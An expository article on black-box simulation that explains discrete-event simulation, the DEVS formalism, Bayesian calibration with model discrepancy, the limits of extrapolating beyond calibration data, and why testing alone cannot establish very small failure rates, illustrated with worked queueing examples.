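# Black-box simulation for testing systems under conditions that cannot be produced experimentally

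## What a black-box simulation is and how it runs

A simulation is a model that people run to find out how a real system would behave. In a black-box simulation, the model represents at least one component of the system only by its externally observable behaviour (what goes in, what comes out, and when). It leaves out that component's inner workings, sometimes because nobody knows them and sometimes because they are too complicated to use. Engineers run such simulations to study communication networks, factories, aircraft and software, and to test AI systems, whose builders can often observe a behaviour without being able to explain it.

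### Conditions that nobody can produce

The simplest way to learn how a system behaves is to try it. White and Ingalls (2018), in *The Basics of Simulation*, note that a direct trial may be expensive, slow, disruptive, unsafe or illegal, or that the system may exist only as a concept. The last case is common in design work. Spiwoks, in *Discrete-Event Simulation for Trigger and Data Acquisition Systems in High-Energy Physics*, simulates the equipment that will select and record particle collisions in future experiments, before there is a machine to measure.

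Failures are also hard to observe in trials because they are rare, and they become rarer as a system improves. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that safety testing often comes late in development, when systems are mature and their failures can be extremely rare. If a system fails on average once in a million hours of operation, a thousand-hour trial has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of showing a failure.

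A rare event can happen under ordinary conditions but is too improbable to turn up in a test of feasible size, whereas an extreme condition is an input or load outside the range of the data behind the model. For example, a web service might receive about five requests a second and be able to handle about ten. At that rate, a chance cluster of slow requests will very rarely delay a user by several seconds, which is a rare event. A surge to fifteen requests a second is an extreme condition, and delays of several seconds are common under that load.

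Rare events and extreme conditions need different remedies. For a rare event, the modeller has data on the right conditions and needs only more runs. The modeller can simulate more of them, or use the importance-sampling methods that Corso and colleagues survey, which make the failure more likely in the simulation and then correct the estimate for that change. More runs don't help with an extreme condition, because every run of a model fitted at five requests a second relies on the same untested assumption about what happens at fifteen. The modeller needs measurements at the higher load, or knowledge of a mechanism that still holds there. Both problems can also occur in a single run. A chance cluster of requests may build a queue longer than any in the data, and the real service may slow down at that length in a way that nobody has recorded.

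### Two arrangements under one name

Engineers use the term "black box" for two different arrangements. In the first, a model of a component's outward behaviour replaces the component. Menner, in *Introduction to Modeling and Simulation*, gives the example of a communications network. A modeller studying how late messages arrive may not need the details of how each switching station manipulates bits, and can replace them with the time the station takes. That time, fixed or drawn from a distribution, is the component model. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) calls this "aggregation", which means grouping several aspects of the real system and treating them as one item.

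In the second arrangement, the real component runs in a simulated environment, and the tester does not look inside it. Corso and colleagues describe this arrangement in terms of a system under test, an environment and a safety property, such as that a car never hits a pedestrian. The tester chooses a sequence of disturbances x, such as the pedestrians' movements. The environment and the system together turn that sequence into a sequence of states, s = f(x), and the tester checks whether s breaks the safety property. The tester never needs to know the rule by which the system chose its actions. Corso and colleagues consider a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and they include large neural networks. Analysts can prove some properties of a small network from its weights (the numbers set by training), but such proofs are generally infeasible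 for networks with millions or billions of weights.

Meyer, Andelfinger and colleagues (2022), in *Seamless Simulation-Based Verification and Validation of Event-Driven Software Systems*, used the second arrangement to run the components of a system for diagnosing rare genetic diseases against simulated laboratories. They modelled the laboratories and the gateway components through which laboratories reach the software, and left the other components as they would be in use. The components exchanged messages through a central simulator, which held each message until a virtual clock reached the right time. This let the team study, without involving patients, a feedback loop in which laboratories send diagnoses to the software and the software's classifications influence later diagnoses.

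The real component still does not run exactly as it would in service. Processes that overlap in virtual time run one after another on the test machine, so a fault that occurs only when two processes access the same memory at the same time would never appear. Meyer and colleagues therefore forbid shared memory between processes.

The likely cause of a wrong result differs between the two arrangements. When a component model replaces a switching station, the real station may behave differently from the model. When the real software runs against simulated laboratories, the likely cause is the simulated laboratories, which may send cases that no real laboratory would send or omit cases that real laboratories send every week. Many studies combine the arrangements, since the artificial users around a real system are themselves component models.

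Both differ from a simulation built on known mechanisms, where the modeller specifies the parts, their connections and the laws that govern them, then computes what follows. Zeigler, Praehofer and Kim (2000) write in *Introduction to Systems Modeling Concepts* that anyone who knows a system's structure can deduce its behaviour, but the behaviour usually fits more than one structure. They use a forest to illustrate the levels of knowledge between behaviour and structure. An observer who records only lightning and smoke finds that similar bolts can produce heavy smoke or almost none. Someone who also knows whether the vegetation was dry can predict which will happen. Someone who knows how each bolt changes the forest can also predict the effect of a second bolt, which does nothing where the trees have already burnt but starts a major fire where the first bolt only dried out wet vegetation.

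Knowing how a system works internally also permits stronger conclusions. Given a mathematical model of the system, formal verification can prove that no failure exists, although Corso and colleagues note that it often does not scale to large problems. Black-box testing can find failures, and confidence grows as more samples pass without one, but proving that none exist could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples. The boundary between black-box and white-box simulation is not sharp. A network simulation may model the mechanisms of the links and queues but represent each station only by its processing time. Engineers also sometimes treat a system as a black box even though they have its full design, because the design does not help answer their question.

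### Discrete-event simulation, step by step

Many black-box simulations are discrete-event simulations, in which the system's state changes only at scheduled moments and the clock jumps from one to the next. This method suits components whose internal workings are hidden, because a component model has to supply only its outputs and when they occur.

The program stores the system's current state as a set of variables. For a single queue, the number of customers in it is enough. The program also keeps a list of future events in time order. At each step, it removes the earliest event from the list, moves the clock to that event's time, updates the state, and adds any new events that result from the change. White and Ingalls give the example of a call centre at noon, where the next event on the list is a call due at 12:01:40. The program moves the clock directly to that time, while a program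 that advanced one second at a time would need a hundred steps to reach it.

Spiwoks needs only two main rules to simulate a queue with one server. When a customer arrives and the server is idle, the server becomes busy and the program schedules a departure; if the server is busy, the customer joins the queue. When a customer departs and the queue is empty, the server becomes idle; otherwise the next customer moves up and the program schedules another departure. A third event generates new arrivals, which keeps the run going.

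Suppose an observer has only a web service's log, which records when each request arrived and when its answer left. Five requests arrived at 0.00, 0.05, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.45 seconds, and their answers left at 0.10, 0.22, 0.26, 0.49 and 0.59 seconds. If the service handles one request at a time in order of arrival, each service time is the request's departure time minus its arrival time or the previous departure time, whichever is later. The second request arrived at 0.05 but had to wait until the first answer left at 0.10, so its service took 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12 seconds. The five service times are 0.10, 0.12, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.10 seconds, and a simulation that uses them runs as follows.

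| Clock (s) | Event | Requests in the system | Events left on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Request 1 arrives, service starts | 1 | arrival 2 at 0.05, departure 1 at 0.10 |
| 0.05 | Request 2 arrives and waits | 2 | arrival 3 at 0.08, departure 1 at 0.10 |
| 0.08 | Request 3 arrives and waits | 3 | departure 1 at 0.10, arrival 4 at 0.40 |
| 0.10 | Request 1 leaves, 2 starts | 2 | departure 2 at 0.22, arrival 4 at 0.40 |
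| 0.22 | Request 2 leaves, 3 starts | 1 | departure 3 at 0.26, arrival 4 at 0.40 |
| 0.26 | Request 3 leaves, server idle | 0 | arrival 4 at 0.40 |
| 0.40 | Request 4 arrives, service starts | 1 | arrival 5 at 0.45, departure 4 at 0.49 |
| 0.45 | Request 5 arrives and waits | 2 | departure 4 at 0.49 |
| 0.49 | Request 4 leaves, 5 starts | 1 | departure 5 at 0.59 |
| 0.59 | Request 5 leaves, server idle | 0 | none |

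The program collects statistics during the run. White and Ingalls distinguish counts, tallies (one value for each customer) and time-weighted averages. The count here is five requests. The tally of time in the system, from arrival to departure, is 0.10, 0.17, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.14 seconds, with a mean of 0.136. The server was busy for 0.45 of the 0.59 seconds, or 76% of the time, and the time-weighted average number of requests in the system was 1.15.

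The simulated departures match the log exactly because the service times came from it. But the same log could also come from a service that gives each request its own handler on arrival, so that no request waits, with handling times of 0.10, 0.17, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.14 seconds. If all five requests arrive together at time zero, the last answer leaves at 0.45 seconds with one server and at 0.18 seconds with separate handlers. The log gives no basis for choosing between these predictions, the same problem as in the forest example.

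For longer runs, the program draws the times at random instead of using times entered by hand. It generates numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 and converts them to times. In an example from White and Ingalls, a delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 20 minutes, so a draw of 0.7312 becomes 10 + 0.7312 × 10 = 17.312 minutes. Other distributions need other conversions. The numbers are usually not truly random, because a fixed formula produces them. Menner counts it as an advantage that a modeller can reproduce the same stream exactly and so give two models the same inputs.

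In its long-run form, the web service receives requests at random at an average rate of 5 a second and completes them at an average rate of 10 a second while busy. Both the gaps between arrivals and the service times follow the exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones increasingly rare. The program converts a draw U into an exponential time by dividing −ln(U) by the rate, so a draw of 0.7312 gives a service time of 0.031 seconds. The distribution is memoryless, which means that a service still in progress will take another 0.1 seconds on average, however long it has already lasted.

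For this queue one can find the mean time in the system, W, without simulating anything. A new request finds on average L requests in the system. Each of them needs 0.1 seconds on average, including the one in progress, and the new request needs 0.1 seconds for itself, so W = 0.1 × (L + 1). In the long run the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average stay, so L = 5W. Putting the second equation into the first gives W = 0.5W + 0.1, and hence W = 0.2 seconds and L = 1. For other rates the same steps give

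W = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate).

At 9 arrivals a second, the mean time would be 1 second, and at 9.9 it would be 10 seconds. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit, so there is no long-run mean. Small changes in load near capacity therefore have large effects, which are hard to predict from a log gathered at 5 requests a second.

Spiwoks says there is no need to simulate when an exact solution like this exists, but large networks of queues and systems with complicated priority rules mostly have none. The exact result is still useful for checking a simulator, which has a fault if its result for this queue does not settle near 0.2 seconds.

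### Origins, and the DEVS formalism

According to *History of Computer Simulation Software* (Nance and Overstreet, 2017), Keith Douglas Tocher created the first simulation package, the General Simulation Program, in 1958. Specialised programming languages followed, and for years discrete-event models existed almost entirely as code. Zeigler and colleagues contrast this with differential equations, whose mathematics preceded the computer programs by about three centuries. Bernard Zeigler's 1976 book *Theory of Modeling and Simulation* gave discrete-event models a mathematical formalism, the Discrete Event System Specification (DEVS). *The Discrete EVent System specification (DEVS) formalism* (Vangheluwe, 2001) describes DEVS as a rigorous common basis for discrete-event models. In these models, time is continuous, only finitely many relevant events occur in any bounded time interval, and the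 state stays the same between events.

A basic DEVS model consists of a set of states and a few functions on them. For the web service, the time-advance function gives the time until the current request is done. At that moment, the output function sends the answer and the internal transition function changes the state. The external transition function changes the state when a new request arrives, taking into account how long the service has been in its current state. The version used in *DEVS-Scripting* (McLaughlin and Sarjoughian, 2020) has one more function, which determines what happens when an arrival and a departure coincide. Modellers can couple DEVS models by connecting the outputs of some to the inputs of others. Zeigler, Kewley and Wainer stress that the result is also a DEVS model, so an entire network can be a component of a larger model.

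A DEVS model interacts with its surroundings only through its input and output ports, so it is well suited to black-box testing. McLaughlin and Sarjoughian test a simple processor by sending it a job and checking that the same job comes out after the specified time. They then send a second job while the first is still running; the processor should reject it. The tester can confirm that the processor was working on the right job only when that job comes out.

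### Calibration, validation and fidelity

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters so that its output agrees with observations. Menner describes how to do this for random inputs. The modeller picks a type of distribution with the help of graphs and summary statistics, then estimates its parameters, often by maximum likelihood, which selects the values that make the recorded data most probable. The modeller then uses a statistical test to compare the fitted distribution with the data. The modeller can also feed the recorded service times straight into the simulation, which Menner calls a trace-driven model. A trace contains only measured service times, while a fitted distribution also produces longer ones, which a study of rare events needs. However, how often these longer times occur depends on the choice of distribution.

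Calibrating on as little data as the five requests can produce a large error. Their mean service time is 0.09 seconds, which for an exponential distribution gives a fitted rate of 11.1 a second. The four gaps between arrivals average 0.1125 seconds, a rate of 8.9 a second. With these rates the formula predicts a mean time in the system of 0.45 seconds. If the true service and arrival rates were 10 and 5 a second, the correct value would be 0.2 seconds, so the prediction is more than twice the correct value even though every step followed the routine. A longer log would shrink this error but would not remove model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model's output that remains at the best parameter values.

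The calibrated range is the set of conditions that the calibration data cover. If the log comes from hours with three to seven requests a second, then the calibrated range for load is three to seven requests a second, and fifteen is outside it.

Validation checks a calibrated model against observations that were not used to calibrate it. Spiwoks distinguishes it from verification, which establishes only that the program does what the model specifies. (Corso and colleagues use "safety validation" to mean testing whether the system under test is safe.) Zeigler (2019), in *Introduction to Iterative System Computational Foundations and DEVS*, defines levels of agreement between model and system. A model has replicative validity if its behaviour matches the system's, within a tolerance, in every experiment of the kind under study. Predictive validity also requires the model to predict behaviour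 that has not yet been observed, and structural validity requires it to go through the same steps as the system, component by component. The single-server and separate-handler models both reproduce the five timestamps. A burst of simultaneous requests would test their predictions, and at most one of the two models could predict the result correctly.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real system in the respects that matter for the question. A model that reduces a switching station to its processing time may be faithful enough for studying delays but useless for studying corrupted messages. Zeigler warns that a detailed model isn't necessarily accurate, though people often take high fidelity to mean a lot of detail. A very detailed model can be badly wrong if some of its components work differently from the real ones.

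## Theory of calibration: what observed behaviour can and cannot teach a model

Engineers usually calibrate a simulation in stages, because they can measure a system's components before they can observe the whole. They start with guessed parameters and replace them with measurements of single components. Later they adjust the assembled model to fit data from the running system. At every stage they can validate the model by predicting observations before they collect them.

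### From a guess to a measured system

Bayesian statistics gives a rule for updating beliefs about an unknown parameter from one stage to the next. The modeller starts with a prior probability distribution for the parameter and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each possible parameter value. Rescaling the product so that the total probability is one gives the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next batch of data.

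For the web service, the unknown parameter is the service rate μ. Suppose its designers expect about 10 requests a second but would not be surprised by half or double that. They can express this guess as a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.2, which has density proportional to μ·e^(−0.2μ), mean 2/0.2 = 10 and standard deviation √2/0.2 = 7.1. The engineers then run the service alone on a test bench and time 100 requests, which take 10.3 seconds in total. If service times are exponential, the probability of these data is proportional to μ^100·e^(−10.3μ). Multiplying the two expressions gives μ^101·e^(−10.5μ), which is a gamma distribution with shape 102, rate 10.5, mean 9.7 and standard deviation 1.0.

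To validate this component model, the engineers can time another hundred requests. The posterior implies a total of 10.4 seconds, give or take 1.5, allowing for both chance and the remaining uncertainty about μ. A total of 15 seconds would be a reason to doubt the model.

The statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan argue in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) that predictions should reflect the remaining uncertainty, in a passage reproduced in UQ4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*. They object to the common shortcut of running the simulation as if the estimate, here 9.7, were exact. The uncertainty matters a lot near capacity. With 9 requests arriving a second, a rate of exactly 9.7 gives a mean time in the system of 1.4 seconds, but the posterior leaves a 23% chance that μ is below 9, in which case the queue grows without limit.

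Ten thousand timed requests with the same average would cut the standard deviation to 0.1 and settle that question. But if the bench test sent requests one at a time, the timings would still give no information about a load of fifteen requests a second, because the calculation assumes that μ is the same at every load.

Suppose the engineers now connect the service to its users. At 5 requests a second they measure a mean time of 0.30 seconds between request and answer, whereas the model with μ = 9.7 predicts 0.21. They could match the measurement by lowering μ to 8.33, or by keeping 9.7 and assuming that the network adds 0.09 seconds to every request. At 8 requests a second, the first correction predicts a mean time of 3 seconds and the second about 0.7. The bench test barely helps them choose, since 8.33 is less than one and a half standard deviations below 9.7.

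### An equation for imperfect simulators

Kennedy and O'Hagan's method includes both kinds of correction in one equation. In the notation of Vaidyanathan (2014), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, it reads

z_i = ρ·η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + e_i.

One of their examples is the 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia, which spread radioactive ruthenium over the surrounding land. In this example, z_i is the amount of ruthenium measured at place i, and x_i is the position of that place relative to the source and the wind. The simulator η models how a plume disperses and settles. Its unknown calibration parameters θ are the logarithm of the amount of material that escaped and the speed at which it settled. The factor ρ rescales the simulator's output and is often set to 1. The model discrepancy at position x_i is δ(x_i), and e_i is the measurement noise.

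Repeating a measurement at the same place averages out the noise, which differs each time, but leaves the discrepancy unchanged. Nearby places usually have similar discrepancies.

δ is unknown, so Kennedy and O'Hagan give it a Gaussian process prior, which is a probability distribution over whole curves in which values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated and values far apart are nearly independent. They can use the same kind of prior for the simulator's output at inputs where they have not run it. In *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, O'Hagan (2016) says that one simulator run can take from minutes to months, so a fast statistical substitute, called an emulator, is often necessary. The plume model was fast enough to run directly.

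Vaidyanathan describes how the method used 10 to 25 of the 695 Tomsk measurements for calibration and 670 others for validation. This is a proper check on unused data, but all the data come from one accident and one deposit, so it does not test a prediction for a different release.

### The simple machine

The effect of leaving out δ is easiest to see where the truth is known. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, invented a machine that turns effort x into work. Its true output is

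ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + x/20),

which falls increasingly short of 0.65x because of losses such as friction. The simulator leaves out the losses and assumes output θx. Its parameter has a physical meaning, the efficiency of the machine at very low effort, and the true value is 0.65. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) repeats the example with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.01. The data cover efforts up to 4, where the machine delivers 2.17 units of work and the frictionless model with the true efficiency gives 2.60.

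In *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk on the same machine, O'Hagan (2014) fitted the straight line to simulated data from three ranges of effort. The table gives his estimates of θ, with posterior standard deviations in brackets.

| Measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
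| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the estimate is 3 standard deviations from the true value of 0.65 with 11 measurements and 6.6 with 91, because it hardly moves while its stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero. The analysis treats every gap between model and data as noise that averages out, but the error from the missing friction persists however many measurements are added. The fit therefore settles on the slope that best compensates for the friction over the range of the data. Sargsyan (2015) makes the same general point, that more data do not help when a model has structural errors. The estimate of 0.656 in the table, from 31 measurements at low effort, is almost right only by luck, and it drifts away again with more data.

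A fitted slope of 0.565 predicts work adequately at efforts up to 4. It predicts 3.39 units at effort 6, where the machine delivers 3.00, and 11.3 units at effort 20, where the machine delivers 6.5.

Calibration fails by more in O'Hagan's second example, in which an object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator assumes exponential cooling, but the real cooling follows a different curve. With 91 observations from the first unit of time, the calibrated model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 at time 5.0, with standard deviations of 1.55 and 0.47. The real peak is 12.2, at time 2.24. When the data extend past the peak to time 4, the estimates improve to 11.85 and 2.52, but their standard deviations, 0.08 and 0.04, are still far too small.

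mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of the subject notes that ignoring the discrepancy can also make modellers reject a useful model. If they attribute all error to noise, a model that misses the data by slightly more than the noise looks refuted, even if it is accurate enough for its purpose.

### Why the discrepancy term helps only inside the data

O'Hagan reports that when δ is modelled as a Gaussian process, the posterior for θ in the simple machine example becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulate, though it still misses 0.65. Predictions at effort 1.5, inside the calibrated range, are good and improve with more data. At effort 6, more data do not improve the prediction, because they all come from efforts of 4 or less. The prediction at effort 6 is still tolerable, but predictions get worse at higher efforts.

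The correlations in the Gaussian process explain the difference. If the correlation between the discrepancies at two efforts a distance d apart is e^(−d²), then it is 0.99 for efforts 0.1 apart, and a measurement at one nearly determines the correction at the other. For efforts 2 apart it is only 0.018. The line with slope 0.565 overshoots by 0.09 at effort 4, and applying that single correction to effort 6 would lower the prediction by only 0.002, when the overshoot there is 0.39. A longer correlation distance would carry the correction further, but measurements below 4 cannot establish whether it should. Far from the data, the method's prediction returns to that of the uncorrected simulator, with a wide margin of error that may still be too narrow. Engineers sometimes knowingly use a model far outside its data, as they did with the Crater model when they assessed foam damage to the space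 shuttle Columbia.

A separate problem is that, even inside the range, observations cannot determine the parameter θ. For any value of θ, one can define the discrepancy as δ(x) = ζ(x) − θx, so that θx + δ(x) reproduces the machine exactly. At effort 4, the discrepancy is −0.43 if θ = 0.65 and +0.17 if θ = 0.5. Even unlimited noise-free data would not distinguish these pairs of θ and δ. Statisticians call a parameter non-identifiable when different values give the same distribution of observations.

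Only information from another source can separate θ from δ. O'Hagan supplies it by requiring the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to be decreasing at efforts 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer could know these things about friction without measuring this machine. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic priors of this kind. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* gets a similar correction by assuming no discrepancy over the lowest third of the range and a shift of between 0 and 0.4 over the rest, but concedes that the example is contrived. In *The ball-drop model*, a physics course example from Nuclear TALENT, a standard Gaussian process predicts a falling ball's motion well at times with data, but a reliable estimate of gravity also needs a more informed discrepancy model.

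To extrapolate, the modeller must also know how the discrepancy behaves where there are no data. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) therefore describes extrapolation as much harder than prediction within the observed range.

Recent work tries to reduce the information required. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) splits the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part caused by using the wrong value. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) adds a term for more complicated effects of a wrong parameter and proves that the parameter is then identifiable. The proof requires the modeller to choose in advance the average of the remaining discrepancy over some region of inputs, using zero by default when nothing better is known.

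The choice of region matters a great deal for the simple machine. With perfect data, setting the average discrepancy to zero over efforts from 0 to 4 gives an efficiency of 0.575. Using efforts from 0 to 0.5, where friction has almost no effect, gives 0.639, which is close to the true value. An engineer would need to know where friction is small, and the data do not contain that information. Li and Xiong report accurate predictions for mirrors in chip-making equipment at temperatures well above those used for calibration. This is good evidence that the method can work for a physical simulator, but it still needs a suitable constraint.

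### Models that agree until the load rises

The simple machine has one model with an uncertain parameter. Several models that work in different ways can also fit a black-box component, as they did with the five-request log. Their predictions can be the same for almost everything in a log.

A service might complete 10 requests a second while fewer than ten are present, but only 6 a second when there are ten or more, perhaps because it runs short of memory. At 5 arrivals a second, ten or more requests are present only 0.5% of the time, and the mean time in the system is 0.212 seconds. A service with a constant rate of 9.7 requests a second has the same mean to within a thousandth of a second.

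At 7 arrivals a second, the constant-rate service has a mean time of 0.37 seconds, but the slowing service fails. Sooner or later a chance cluster of arrivals brings the number of requests present to ten, and requests then arrive at 7 a second but leave at 6. The backlog may clear a few times before it grows without limit.

The engineers could in principle tell the two explanations apart from a log, since service times lengthen during the rare crowded periods. At 5 requests a second, however, a log of 100 requests covers about 20 seconds and has at most a one-in-ten chance of including such a period. If the engineers record only hourly averages, even a year of data would be consistent with both explanations. They could settle the matter quickly by sending a burst of twenty requests to the service on the test bench, provided they thought of doing so and a failure there did no harm.

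### Calibrating from outputs alone

The update for the service rate was easy because the probability of the data had a simple formula. For most simulations of networks, markets or traffic, nobody can write down such a formula. The modeller can only choose parameter values, run the simulation and compare its output with the observed data. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* (2021) calls this likelihood-free inference, a method that applies even when the simulator is a black box.

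In the simplest version, the modeller draws a service rate from the prior, simulates a long period with it, and keeps the rate if the simulated mean time is close enough to the recorded one. Repeating this many times gives a collection of rates that approximates the posterior. With a recorded mean of 0.212 seconds and a tolerance of 0.01, the modeller would keep constant rates from about 9.5 to 9.95, and would also keep the slowing service if it were among the candidates. Comparing the longest delays as well as the mean might distinguish the slowing service from a constant rate, given a long enough log.

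When a simulation's output is random, two runs with the same parameters give different results, so a modeller has to decide whether a mismatch with the data is due to chance or to wrong parameters. *Calibrating Over-Parametrized Simulation Models* presents a method for cases where many parameter combinations fit equally well. The method looks for an eligibility set, the set of all parameter values whose output is statistically compatible with the data, instead of a single best value. To predict behaviour under stress, the modeller can run the simulation with every member of the set and report the whole spread of outcomes. According to the paper, the full set becomes difficult to find when there are many parameters.

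*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) takes a similar approach, history matching, which looks for all the inputs that reproduce the system's history acceptably well, allowing for every known source of uncertainty. The paper also proposes estimating part of the discrepancy by experimenting on the simulator itself. The modeller runs the simulator many times at one set of inputs, making small changes to its simplifying assumptions, for example by adding random noise to each step or letting a fixed parameter drift over time. The average shift and the spread of the results measure how much those assumptions matter. The modeller repeats this at other inputs and uses an emulator to interpolate between them.

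Goldstein and colleagues call this part internal discrepancy. External discrepancy is whatever such experiments cannot reveal, including processes nobody knew to put in the model, and the modeller has to estimate it by judgement. For the web service, any effect of queue length on speed would count as internal if the modeller thought of varying it. Otherwise it would be external, and no number of simulation runs would reveal it. The eligibility set has the same limit, because it can contain only models that somebody has written.

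Li and Xiong's theorem assumes a deterministic simulator, one that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so it does not by itself cover a simulator whose output is random. Most of the methods that do handle randomness leave several explanations consistent with the observed behaviour.

### What a known mechanism adds

Engineers do extrapolate, often successfully, when they know how a system works. For example, after the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons laboratories had to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. They used records of earlier explosive tests, experiments on materials and parts, and simulations of the physics.

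The laboratories express many of these judgements through a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Analysts divide the weapon's operation into steps and identify, for each, a quantity that must pass a threshold for the next step to succeed. The margin M is the distance between the best estimate of that quantity and the threshold. The uncertainty U combines the uncertainties in both. In an invented example, a step might need 10 units of energy and receive 14, so M is 4. If the threshold is uncertain by 1 unit and the energy by 1.5, adding them gives a U of 2.5, and M/U is 1.6. If ageing reduces the energy to 12 units and raises its uncertainty to 2, the ratio falls to 2/3 and the analysts can no longer be confident that the next step will succeed.

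Knowing the mechanism does not by itself make such a calculation safe. The simple machine's simulator has the correct mechanism except that it leaves out friction. Even with the true efficiency of 0.65, it predicts 3.90 units of work at effort 6. The real value is 3.00, and the wrong efficiency gives a closer prediction of 3.39. U likewise contains only the uncertainties that somebody has identified, so a missing physical process could change the energy or the threshold without changing the calculated ratio.

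Weapons engineers have more than equations to justify extrapolating. They can test some materials and parts separately under conditions close to those in a nuclear explosion, compare the simulation with past explosive tests, and keep the warheads close to the tested designs so that the extrapolation stays short. They also know that some laws, such as conservation of energy, hold under every condition. *Model Discrepancy*, a set of lecture slides on this problem, recommends placing the uncertainty in the parts of a model that one does not trust, separate from trusted parts such as conservation laws. For the simple machine, that would mean attaching the uncertainty to a law of friction, which engineers could then test at effort 6 on a single bearing.

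A black-box model has much less of this support. Some of the simulation around the component is trustworthy at any load, since every request that has entered the service must be waiting, in progress or finished. But the component model is only a summary of past behaviour. It has no internal parts that engineers can test separately, and no law fixes its behaviour at a higher load.

Engineers can still calculate a margin for a service that slows under load, but the result may be meaningless. If requests arrive at 7 a second and the service's estimated rate is 9.7, the margin is 2.7 requests a second. With a standard deviation of 1.0 as the uncertainty, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is a comfortable 2.7. But if the real service slows to 6 a second when ten requests are present, its margin under those conditions is −1. The procedure was correct, but it used a capacity that the service does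 not have at that load. Engineers extrapolate all the time, but that is little reason to trust the margin for such a component unless they have measured the component at or near the new condition.

### When a component changes

Calibration data also lose their value when the component changes. Suppose a new software version of the service completes only 6 requests a second, and the engineers time 20 requests, which take 3.33 seconds in total. If they add these to the 100 old measurements, the posterior has a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so the true rate is 3.5 standard deviations below the estimate. At 5 arrivals a second, a rate of 8.8 gives a mean time of 0.26 seconds, but the new version takes 1 second. If the engineers discard the old data and update their original guess with only the 20 new measurements, the posterior has a mean of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 1.3,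 which is less precise but much closer to the true rate.

A validation check would have given a warning. The old posterior implies a total of about 2.1 seconds for 20 requests, give or take 0.5, and 3.33 seconds is well outside that range. But the check requires running the new version, and the decision whether to release it may depend on a prediction made before then.

Discarding all the old data is wasteful if the versions are similar. The engineers can instead give each old measurement less weight. If each counts as a tenth of a new one, the posterior mean is 7.0 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the true rate is within one standard deviation of it. The right weight depends on how similar the versions are, and before the new one has run, the engineers can judge that only from what they know about the change.

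A new version can also match the old one in every routine measurement and still fail at a different point. It might still complete 10 requests a second but begin to slow when six requests are present instead of ten. Weapons engineers have a related problem when they replace an ageing part, because the warhead then differs slightly from the one in the test records. But they can use physics to work out which steps the part affects and concentrate their experiments there. Engineers who cannot tell which behaviours an update to a black-box component has changed have to repeat the old measurements, including any they made under stress.

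## Theory of rare events: estimating probabilities too small to observe

Engineers who test a system many times without a failure can only put an upper bound on its probability of failure. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. A failure probability above 3/n would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of sets of n trials, so 3/n is an upper bound with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.003. One failure among the n trials raises the bound to 4.7/n.

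### How long a plain test would take

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need 12.5 years. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode without a fatal crash. By the 3/n rule, their death rate could still have been as high as 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human rate.

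Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. If it is 20% safer, it needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this, which would take the hundred cars 500 years. If it is only 5% safer, it needs 215 billion miles. Road testing is feasible for more common events. For example, 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that the fleet's crash rate is no higher than the reported human rate.

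*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters for a fleet twice as safe as human drivers. By RAND's method, such a fleet would have to drive about 500 million miles for an even chance of being proven safer, but an exact calculation gives about 840 million. The inaccuracy hardly matters at 11 billion miles, where one would expect about a hundred deaths, and it does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.

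Safety-critical software has to meet far stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses the example of a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission. Whether a program contains a fault is not random, but the inputs that trigger the fault arrive at random, so testers can treat failures as random events. At the allowed rate, the system would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the 3/n rule, 95% confidence that the system meets its target requires about three times as much testing.

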